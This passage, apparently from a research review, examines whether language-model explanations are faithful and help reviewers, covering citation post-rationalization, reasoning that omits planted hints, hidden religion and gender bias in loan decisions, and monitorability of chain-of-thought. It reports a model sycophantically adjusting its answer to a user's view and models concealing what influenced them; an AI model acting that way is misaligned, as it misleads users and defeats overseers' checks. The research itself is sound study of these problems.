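The predictors in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

People's accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of that added confidence may have come from seeing the same question twice. Even so, a reviewer who feels sure of a prediction is less likely to run the test that would show whether it is right.

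The result also depended on how the researchers created the related questions:

| Source of the related question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adding background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replacing a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Reversing an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Changing a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Free rewriting by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
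| Free rewriting by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Free rewriting by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Each row covers only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. But the measured benefit of explanations was absent on the freely rewritten questions and averaged 4 points across the other four types. To interpret a simulatability score, readers therefore need to know which related cases the researchers chose. For a hospital or a lender, the relevant cases are those that resemble its own decisions.

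The participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. Sometimes a plausible detail misled participants. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

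Language models that took the same kind of test gained far more from the explanations, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Their predictions matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The gains of 11% to 37% measured with language models may therefore greatly overstate how much the same explanations would help a doctor or loan officer.

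### Training models to give more predictive explanations

Researchers can also train a model to write reasons that make its behaviour easier to predict. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply this idea to the reasoning a model writes before its answer, so it helps a reviewer only if the software displays that reasoning. The main version of their method works like this:

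1. The researchers add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers.
2. The model answers the question with and without the cue.
3. Another model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator gets it right, or gives up after ten attempts.
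5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

The model can do well by reporting that a cue changed its answer, and by not citing a cue that had no effect. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-driven answers the simulator could detect from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. On general-knowledge questions, a score that combines detection and false alarms rose by about 35 points.

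The improvement did not extend far beyond such cues. When the cue was against an answer instead of for one, the combined score rose only from 53% to 57%. In a separate version of the training, which used ordinary related questions instead of planted cues, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Hase and Potts also found that training on one version did not help with the other. Some real records contain something like a cue, such as a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis, but changing most of the facts a reviewer might want to vary is more like asking one of the ordinary related questions.

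Karvonen and colleagues used more varied training data, mostly from real conversations in which they had tested what changed the model's answer. The trained models became better at predicting whether a given change would alter their answers, including on kinds of conversation they had not trained on. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model given the same conversation. Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often contained specific, confident counterfactuals that were wrong.

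Even when this kind of training succeeds, the model's answers stay largely the same. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and adds that she thinks it was not. Before training, the model agrees with her and does not mention that her opinion affected its answer. After training, it reasons that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and still tells her that she did nothing wrong.

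## Does an explanation show what produced the answer?

In the doughnut example, the model's explanation cited the user's opinion, which had influenced the answer. Other explanations give plausible, even correct, reasons that had no part in producing the answer.

Suppose a lender's model recommends refusing a loan because the applicant's debts are 43% of gross income and the limit is 40%. The loan officer does the division, finds that the figure is right and accepts the refusal. The file also contains a note that another lender once turned the applicant down, which the lender's policy says to ignore. Someone later edits the file and runs the model again:

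| Version of the file | Debts as a share of gross income | Note about the other lender | Model's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% | Present | Refuse |
| Lower debts | 30% | Present | Refuse |
| No note | 43% | Absent | Approve |

The original refusal followed the policy, and the explanation gave a sound reason for it, but the note had caused the refusal. Without the note, the model would have approved a loan that the policy forbids. This can happen because a language model has learned from text how people defend all sorts of conclusions, so it can usually write a good reason for an answer, whatever led to that answer.

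### Planting words in an unused passage

Citations have an equivalent problem called post-rationalization, where the model already has an answer and then attaches a source to it. Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition of a faithful citation. Altering the relevant information in the cited document should make the model change its statement or draw on something else. Adding irrelevant material to the other documents should not change the citation.

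In 2024 they ran a version of the second test on Command R+, a large model that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents:

1. The model answered a question from five Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers copied a few words of a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage among its sources.
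4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for those words.

The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked the passage at random. It did so in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages exclude the roughly one-third of runs in which the model did not repeat the original statement.

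Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in September 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one example, they asked who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an old Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

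Khan and Bhuyan also ran the model without the planted words, as a control, to measure how often it would have cited the passage anyway. For a passage that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original input and the model was set to give the same output each time. When the model had already cited a passage for another statement, it cited that passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time after planting, but 100% of the time without planting. The count is therefore meaningful only if it is limited to the statement the words came from. With that limit, planting moved 11% to 20% of citations to these passages.

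The main results are for relevant passages that the model had not cited:

| Question set | Source of the passages | Citations tested | Citations that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Other web pages | 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as about one unfaithful citation in seven. The combined rate for the three sets is 12.9%, closer to one in eight. They could not explain why the rate was so much lower on RAGTruth, where the answers were longer and the passages came from elsewhere on the web.

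All of these rates are far below the 57% from 2024. The earlier study left out runs in which the original statement did not reappear, but that explains only a minor part of the gap. The rest probably comes from the model or from how it was set up to cite. Command R+ chose which documents to cite before it wrote its answer, then added the citations in a separate step.

### What a moved citation proves

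The Ledger example shows that matching words can be enough to decide where a citation goes. It does not show that the first citation was unfaithful, because the model may have used the passage about Ledger the first time. An unchanged citation doesn't prove faithfulness either. A model can answer from memory and still cite the passage that best supports the answer, and four stray words elsewhere might not change that citation. The rate of one in seven therefore measures how often planting words this way moves a citation, and the true share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

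Khan and Bhuyan also note that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, since they had told the model to answer only from the numbered passages and the planted words were in that passage. They did not check by hand how many of the moved citations fit this reading.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether a common kind of training makes citations more faithful. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model practises on questions with known answers, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it in this way. None of the three had a reliably lower rate of moved citations than the original model on any question set. One, R-Search, did 3 percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so the test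 could have missed a small improvement.

The result makes sense, because a reward for the final answer is the same whichever passage the model cites. But the test did not let the agents run their own searches, as their developers had trained them to do. All four models also have only about 7 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers have tested written reasoning in a similar way, by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early work. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a biasing feature, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option. The feature shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning did not mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which are trained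 to work through a problem at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

Young ran a larger version with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning openly depended on the hint. It did so in 69.7% of cases overall, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by hint:

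| What the hint stated | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed it as the answer | 69.9% |
| An automatic grading system expected it | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint put the wrong answer first in the list of options, and Young left it out of this comparison because it changed few answers.

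The rates depend heavily on how researchers define acknowledgement. A looser method, which counted almost any mention of the hint, put the rate for the professor hint at 97.3%. So the reasoning often mentioned the professor without making clear that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. The wording of the hints also matters. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's test, compared with 39% in the Anthropic study, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints.

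A reviewer usually sees the final answer rather than the reasoning behind it. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hints about 87.5% of the time, but the final answers mentioned them only about 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. But the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so the answers may have been too short to include the hints. In either case, someone who read only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

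### Newer models and retrieved records

A hint in a question is easy to spot, but in practice a model may pick up a bias from a document it retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, using 15 open models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model can infer the user's politics from a summary or from raw material such as emails or browsing history. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a search that the model appeared to have run.

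They then measured how often the reasoning behind answers that took the user's side recorded a decision to suit the user. On every model, this happened less often when the information came from the search result than when it came from the message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. The first gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

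The study combines two rates to show how often an answer follows a preference silently:

silent share = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half of the answers follow the user's preference, and the decision to do so appears in the reasoning for 40% of those, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference without the reasoning showing it. Some of these may be coincidences. Averaged over the models, answers took the user's side between 43% and 58% of the time, and with only two sides to choose from, a model could often agree with a user by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding scenarios in which the model took a firm side without any information about the user. They do not claim that the preference caused each answer.

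These results suggest that a model's reasoning is less likely to show that a statement influenced the answer if the statement came from a referral letter in the patient's record than if the doctor typed it. Outsiders cannot run this test properly on the leading commercial models because the raw reasoning is hidden.

### Steps that make no difference

Reasoning can also include steps that have no effect on the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing one sentence of their reasoning at a time. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, this changed the answer less than 18% of the time. Two models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, depended much more on what they had written. The tasks were judging the tone of film reviews and solving school maths problems. Strong models can often do these without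 writing anything down, so the written steps may matter more on harder problems.

DeepSeek-R1 therefore relied on its written steps in this test but often left out the hint in the Anthropic study. These findings are compatible, since a model may need every step it writes and still be influenced by something it never writes down. Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding correct answers made models acknowledge hints only modestly more often, and that the gains then levelled off. More direct training may work better. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to keep as much information as possible about its output in its reasoning. The method made the models' behaviour easier to predict from their reasoning on three sets of tests.

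Frontier models also increasingly solve hard problems without showing any reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that this ability improves as pretraining makes a model better at predicting text.

### If the reviewer can check the answer

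Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision that a reviewer can verify. They compare models with people, who often solve a problem by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. The justification does not describe how the person found the answer, but someone else can still use it to check the answer. Conversely, the weights of a large statistical model describe its workings exactly, but hardly anyone could use them to check a prediction.

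In ordinary use, a careful reader can find out whether the cited passage supports the claim. If it does, and is reliable and current, the claim is as well founded as it would be if the model had used the passage. Fok and Weld are right about this kind of decision. The loan officer who confirmed that debts were 43% of gross income had good grounds to refuse the loan, even though the note had swayed the model. Khan and Bhuyan object that post-rationalization defeats the reader's check, because the reader finds the words of the claim in the cited passage and is wrongly reassured. But their objection describes a passage into which researchers have pasted those words.

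### If the reviewer cannot check the answer

Nobody can verify in advance whether a borrower will repay, so a reviewer might want to judge the model's reasoning instead. To do that, the reviewer would need the explanation to be faithful. Wallat and colleagues have the same concern about complex legal and medical documents.

Faithfulness alone does not seem to be enough to improve people's decisions. Fok and Weld cite studies that found no significant difference in decision quality between models whose workings people can inspect and models that needed an approximate explanation afterwards. Those studies used much simpler models than today's. Still, a reviewer may know exactly which factors a model weighed without knowing whether it weighed them well.

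The model's track record may be a better guide. Fok and Weld propose that a person is right to accept a model's answer if the model can be expected to do better than the person, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. A lender can estimate from past loans whether the model will do better, without reading any explanations. But that estimate is of little use for an unusual applicant, and a faithful explanation might then show that the model had missed what was unusual.

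An explanation is most useful here when it discloses something that should not have counted, such as the note from the other lender. The absence of such a disclosure is weaker evidence. Suppose an improper factor sways a model in 20 of every 100 cases, and its explanations never mention the factor in the other 80. If the explanations disclose the factor in 70% of the cases it sways, 86 explanations don't mention it, and the factor swayed 6 of those cases, or 7%. If they disclose it in only 30%, 94 explanations don't mention it, and the factor swayed 14 of those cases, or 15%. The 70% and 30% disclosure rates are close to what Young found for reasoning and for final answers, respectively. At the lower rate, an explanation that doesn't mention the factor reduces the reviewer's estimate of the risk only from 20% to 15%.

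### Factors that must not count

Some factors must not influence a decision, even if the decision itself is defensible. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that models do not mention when they decide on loans, job applications and university admissions. Their software proposed factors that might matter, made paired versions of each application that differed in one factor, and compared the decisions. It reported a factor if changing that factor had a statistically significant effect and the model's reasoning cited the factor in at most 30% of the decisions that changed.

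In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. It called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but said in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't give religion as a reason for either decision. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. Five of the seven models favoured women in loan decisions, by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and usually didn't give gender as a reason.

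The applications were synthetic, and a language model wrote the altered versions, so some may have differed in more than the intended factor. The models date from 2025. The effects are averages, and a single changed decision could be due to chance.

Checking the answer protects against this kind of influence only where a rule settles the case. If the policy requires refusal above 40% and the loan officer checks every application, the applicant's religion cannot change the outcome. Where the officer has discretion, approval and refusal may both be reasonable, and a forbidden factor can decide between them without producing an answer that anyone could call wrong. In such cases the objection to Fok and Weld's view succeeds, and they accept that fairness and audits raise different questions from the accuracy of a single decision.

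But this doesn't mean the explanation should reassure the loan officer. In the religion example, each explanation was reasonable on its own, and the researchers found the bias only by comparing decisions. A lender can make such comparisons without reading any explanations. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. The loan example gives this argument some support, because an applicant who challenges a refusal usually has only one decision and one explanation as evidence.

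### Trust in later cases

Reviewers usually see more than one decision, and they may check less after a run of good ones. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations could help here. They mention experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often fails there. The photographers could have learned this from bad pictures, without any explanation from the camera, but doctors and lenders may wait years to find out which decisions were wrong.

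Explanations have not yet proved a good substitute for that experience. In Hong and Roth's experiment, they improved people's predictions of a model's answers by only two percentage points. Unfaithful explanations could also mislead people about how a model will behave. Suppose a model has recommended the right dose for a hundred patients with weak kidneys, citing the prescribing guideline each time. A revised guideline then raises the threshold for halving the dose. If the model had been using the guideline, its advice will change, but if it had been answering from memory and adding the citation afterwards, it will keep giving the old advice to patients between the two thresholds, perhaps with a citation to the new guideline. A doctor who stopped checking the guideline after a hundred good answers will not notice the error.

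Faithfulness therefore matters most to someone deciding whether it is safe to check less. The hospital cannot decide that from the hundred correct answers, because both models would have given them. It could instead use the first of Wallat and colleagues' tests, giving the model a copy of the guideline with a different threshold and seeing whether the recommended doses change. It would have to repeat the test for other drugs and documents, because the rate of moved citations in Khan and Bhuyan's study varied fivefold between question sets.

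## Which errors does each kind of explanation expose?

A hospital can test whether a model uses a guideline by swapping in an altered version, but this won't show whether the model misread a blood result or overlooked an allergy. Reviewers need different checks for different errors, and some explanations give them a better starting point than others. The invented loan application is simple enough to use for comparing all three kinds of explanation.

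As before, debts are limited to 40% of gross income. The applicant's debts of £1,350 are within that limit, at 39.7% of gross income (£3,400). The model wrongly recommended refusal because it divided the debts by take-home pay (£3,000), which gives 45%.

### One mistake, three explanations

Suppose the loan officer sees one of these:

- **Citation-based:** "Refuse. Debt payments are 45% of income (payslip, credit report), above the limit of 40% (lending policy, section 4)."
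- **Rule-based:** "Refuse if debt payments exceed 40% of gross income. Debt payments are £1,350 and take-home pay is £3,000. 1,350 ÷ 3,000 = 45%, so refuse."
- **Counterfactual:** "I would have recommended approval if debt payments had been £1,200 or less."

The citation-based explanation looks correct until the officer opens the payslip, which lists both gross and take-home pay. Even then, she may find the £3,000, confirm that £1,350 is 45% of it and stop there. She needs both documents to find the mistake, because the payslip shows that £3,000 is take-home pay, but only the policy shows that the lender counts gross pay.

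In the rule-based explanation, she can see the error without opening another document, because the rule refers to gross income and the next sentence gives take-home pay. But if the model had mislabelled the figure and written "gross income is £3,000", the derivation would look correct, and she would have to check the figure against the payslip.

The counterfactual is true. If she runs the model again with debts of £1,200, it recommends approval, because £1,200 is 40% of £3,000. This test confirms how the model behaves but doesn't show that it used the wrong income. She could find the error by calculating the real limit, which is 40% of £3,400, or £1,360. That is well above £1,200, so she would know something was wrong. But it is also above the applicant's actual debts, so she would already have settled the case without the model's help. A counterfactual about income, such as "I would have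 recommended approval if take-home pay had been £3,375 or more", would have been more useful because it mentions the figure that the model got wrong.

This comparison favours counterfactuals because it assumes that the model describes its own behaviour correctly. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested often failed to do so.

### Four other errors

**A superseded policy.** The model uses gross pay and gets 39.7%, but applies last year's limit of 35%. The citation leads to a real policy that supports the claim, but it also identifies the document, so the officer can look up whether that version is still in force. The rule-based explanation includes the 35% limit, which she can compare with the current policy. The counterfactual gives only a figure, £1,190, and she would have to work out the current limit to see that this figure is too low.

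**An omitted exception.** Suppose that the applicant's debts are £1,500, or 44.1% of gross pay. A separate section of the policy raises the limit to 50% for applicants with a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't), and the file contains a guarantor's signed letter. The model mentions neither the exception nor the letter. Its citations still support its claims, its derivation is valid, and its counterfactual, that the loan would be approved if the debts were £1,360 or less, is true. The rule-based explanation is slightly more useful because it states a general rule with no exceptions, which the officer can compare with the whole policy. Running the model again without the letter would show that the letter made no difference, but the officer would try this only if she had already thought of guarantors.

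The model might make **an arithmetic slip**, using the right figures but calculating 1,350 ÷ 3,400 as 43%. The rule-based explanation shows the calculation, and an officer who works out that 40% of £3,400 is £1,360 will see that the answer must be below 40%. With the citation-based explanation, she has to find both figures in the sources and redo the division. A counterfactual based on the same slip might give a limit of about £1,250, which she could compare with the correct limit of £1,360.

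**A refusal driven by the applicant's postcode.** The debts are £1,500 and there is no guarantor, so refusal is right, but the model refuses only because of where the applicant lives. As with the note about the other lender, accurate citations and an accurate derivation don't reveal the cause. The counterfactual, that the model would approve the application if the debts were £1,360 or less, is false because the model would still refuse. Running the model again with lower debts reveals this, and then changing the postcode reveals the cause. If the refusal had depended on both the postcode and the debts, though, lower debts might have led to approval, and the counterfactual would then have passed the test.

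The table summarises these judgements, which come from analysing invented cases, not from an experiment. Different wording would change some entries. "On reading" means that a careful officer could find the error by inspection. "Further check" means that the explanation gives her something specific to check. "Not visible" means that nothing in the explanation points towards the error.

| Error | Citation-based | Rule-based | Counterfactual |
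|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay used instead of gross | Further check: open the payslip and the policy | On reading | Further check: compare the stated limit with 40% of gross pay |
| Superseded policy | Further check: look up which version is in force | Further check: compare the rule with the current policy | Further check: work out the limit under the current policy |
| Exception for guarantors left out | Not visible | Further check: compare the rule with the whole policy | Not visible |
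| Arithmetic slip | Further check: find the figures and redo the sum | On reading | Further check: compare the stated limit with 40% of gross pay |
| Refusal driven by postcode | Not visible | Not visible | Further check: run the model with lower debts, then with another postcode |

If a solver had made the decision, rather than a model writing out a derivation afterwards, the arithmetic slip would not have occurred. The postcode error would not have occurred either, unless someone had included the postcode in the rules or facts. The errors from the superseded policy and the missing exception could still have occurred.

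### Why omissions are the hardest

Most of the other errors leave some trace in at least one of the explanations, such as a wrong label, an old limit or a sum that doesn't work, but the missing exception leaves none. The model could give the same explanation, word for word, for an applicant with the same finances and no guarantor, and it would be right. The officer therefore can't tell from the explanation whether the applicant has a guarantor, however carefully she reads it.

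A refusal under the 40% rule also implies that no exception applies. To check this, the officer has to read the rest of the policy and search the file for anything that might trigger an exception.

Reviewers may not always miss omissions more often than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tests whether language models can find omissions in clinical notes, also collects published figures for people. In one study with seeded errors, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The similar rates may mean only that the physicians missed most errors of both kinds. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Radiologists noticed 61.8% of missing words on average, but a missing word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, so they could find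 it just by reading.

A separate tool can give the reviewer a list of possible omissions to check. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes one for hospital summaries written by language models. Two clinicians reviewed its ten strongest suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician judged 56.4% of the suggestions to be clinically meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 28.4%. In 24 of the 25 summaries, the tool found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed. Judging ten suggestions is much easier than searching a whole record, but the reviewer still doesn't know what the tool missed. The clinicians' disagreement also shows that people may differ on what a summary should include.

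### Experiments that compare explanations

No published experiment seems to have given people citation-based, rule-based and counterfactual explanations from a language model for the same decisions. The closest comparison used a much simpler program. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications each. One group had no help, and another saw the program's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation: similar applications, the weight of each factor, a rule fitted with the Anchors method, or three counterfactuals.

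No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy at the researchers' strict threshold (p < 0.01). Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), although participants found them harder to understand than the factor weights. The program was wrong about three of the eight applications, and people who saw its advice followed it on those three 72% to 85% of the time. Its stated confidence clearly affected whether they agreed with it.

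We can infer little about the loan officer's situation from these results. The participants had no written policy to compare the advice with, so even an accurate rule or counterfactual showed them only how the program behaved. Most also had little lending experience.

Experiments with language models have compared narrower sets of explanations. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats, some of it with a deliberately inserted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the correct examples. When the model first wrote a plan and then carried it out, they identified the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct examples, yet more people preferred this format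 overall than any other.

Each format had at most 50 judgements, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a derivation seems able to expose a bad step very well if its layout is simple. The seeded errors were all wrong calculations or false premises, with no missing steps, so the experiment did not test whether people notice omissions.

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, included errors of omission in their study. They gave 90 people ten statements about visits to a shopping website. Some people saw no explanation, some saw the code behind the figures, and some saw a panel listing the steps of the calculation in plain form. Four statements were wrong, two of them because the calculation left out a step. One of these two was meant to give the share of visits by people aged 45 to 70 that came from email, but the calculation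 had no age filter and covered everyone.

| What people saw | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Steps in a panel | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The ratings run from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). The panel appears to work far better than code, but it also marked the incorrect statements and the discrepancies in red, so people who saw it didn't have to find the errors themselves. About half of those who saw code had little or no programming experience. Law and colleagues also measured how accurate the statements seemed to people, not what people would have decided based on them.

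### Combining explanations

Cau and Spano recommend combining kinds of explanation so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses, though they did not test any combinations. The loan case suggests that combining citations with a derivation would help. If every rule and fact in the derivation has a citation, the officer can quickly catch a mislabelled income or an old policy. The derivation shows how the cited figures lead to the answer, so she can also catch a mistake in the calculation.

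A counterfactual also lets a reader test whether the stated rule matches the model's behaviour. If the derivation implies a limit of £1,360 and the model still refuses at £1,300, something other than the rule is affecting the decision. People may not work out such consequences from the rule alone. *Features of Explainability* (2022) summarises an earlier study in which people who saw a system's rules predicted its answers accurately and quickly, but did worse on questions about counterfactuals.

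Even all three together would miss the guarantor. The explanation would also need to list every exception in the policy and state, with a citation for each, whether it applies. The officer could then check a claim of "no guarantor" against the file. The lender could prepare the list once for each version of the policy, so that the model could not leave out an exception.

Adding more explanation can also have drawbacks. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people answers to difficult factual questions, with or without a written explanation and with or without links to sources. When the answer was wrong, people agreed with it this often:

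| | No sources | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Sources reduced overreliance, but adding an explanation brought it back almost to its original level. The explanations were ordinary prose supporting the answer, and a derivation with a citation for each step might do better. But some explanations contained contradictions that people could have found by reading them. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not.

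A written explanation can also discourage people from opening the sources. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims and could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. Of those who saw no written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% of those who saw one kind of explanation and 57% of those who saw another. People who saw explanations didn't follow wrong verdicts significantly more often. But if a model labels take-home pay as gross in an otherwise tidy derivation, an officer who feels no need to open the payslip will miss the mistake.

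## How often do reviewers catch a wrong answer with a convincing explanation?

Only some loan officers will open the payslip and catch the mislabelled income. Researchers measure how often people catch such errors by showing them answers already known to be right or wrong and recording which ones they accept. The results vary widely, partly because the studies use different tasks and measures of success.

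### How researchers test for missed errors

Some studies use a model's own mistakes, which are realistic but may be too few to analyse. Others use seeded errors, which researchers insert themselves so that they can control how many answers are wrong and in what way. In the experiment with 308 people described earlier, Kim and colleagues did something in between. They chose a wrong answer and asked ChatGPT to explain why it was correct.

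In many of these experiments, half the answers are wrong. A good model makes far fewer mistakes in practice, and people may check less carefully when errors are rare.

A study also needs one comparison group that sees the answer without an explanation, to measure what the explanation adds, and another that works without the model, to measure how often people would have made the same mistake anyway, which can be surprisingly often. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced possible diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them, with brief reasons, in only about half.

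When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The 38.8% measures how often doctors made the same mistake independently, so only the remaining 17 percentage points might be attributed to seeing the suggestion. That difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The assistant helped overall, as the doctors' final lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with it and 62.3% without it.

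Researchers also have to score right and wrong answers separately, as the earlier example of a model that is right 90% of the time showed. Suppose that two reviewers judge 100 of that model's answers:

| Reviewer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct judgements | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything unread | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 of 100 | 50% |
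| Checks, with some mistakes | 81 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 87 of 100 | 75% |

A reviewer who reads nothing gets a higher plain accuracy score than one who reads, even though only the one who reads catches any errors. Averaging the share of wrong answers caught with the share of right answers accepted fixes this, because the two shares count equally however rare wrong answers are.

### A balanced measure

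Zhu and colleagues add a further distinction, between answers that a reader can judge without help and answers that they can't. A reader who correctly rejects an obviously wrong answer may have learned nothing from the explanation. So a reader first judges the answer alone, and then the same reader or a comparable one judges it with the explanation. This sorts the answers into four cells:

| Cell | The answer is | Without the explanation, the reader | Score if the reader then accepts everything | Score if the reader ignores the explanation |
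|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP (false positive) | Wrong | Accepted it | 0 | 0 |
| TN (true negative) | Wrong | Rejected it | 0 | 1 |
| FN (false negative) | Right | Rejected it | 1 | 0 |
| TP (true positive) | Right | Accepted it | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The measure, balanced verifiability, is the average of the four cells:

v_bal = ¼ × (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

Each v is the share of answers in that cell that the reader judges correctly with the explanation. A reader who accepts every answer, rejects every answer or repeats every earlier judgement scores 0.5. To score higher, a reader has to correct some earlier mistakes without making as many new ones, though chance can also raise the score if readers' judgements vary from one occasion to the next.

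### Nineteen students

Zhu and colleagues asked 19 university students to judge whether answers to competition-style maths problems were correct. Half of the 40 answers were wrong. Each student judged eight bare answers and eight with the model's full working, with up to four minutes for each and no scratch paper, calculator or other help. Students earned more if they judged more accurately. They were right 83.6% of the time with the bare answers and 80.9% with the working.

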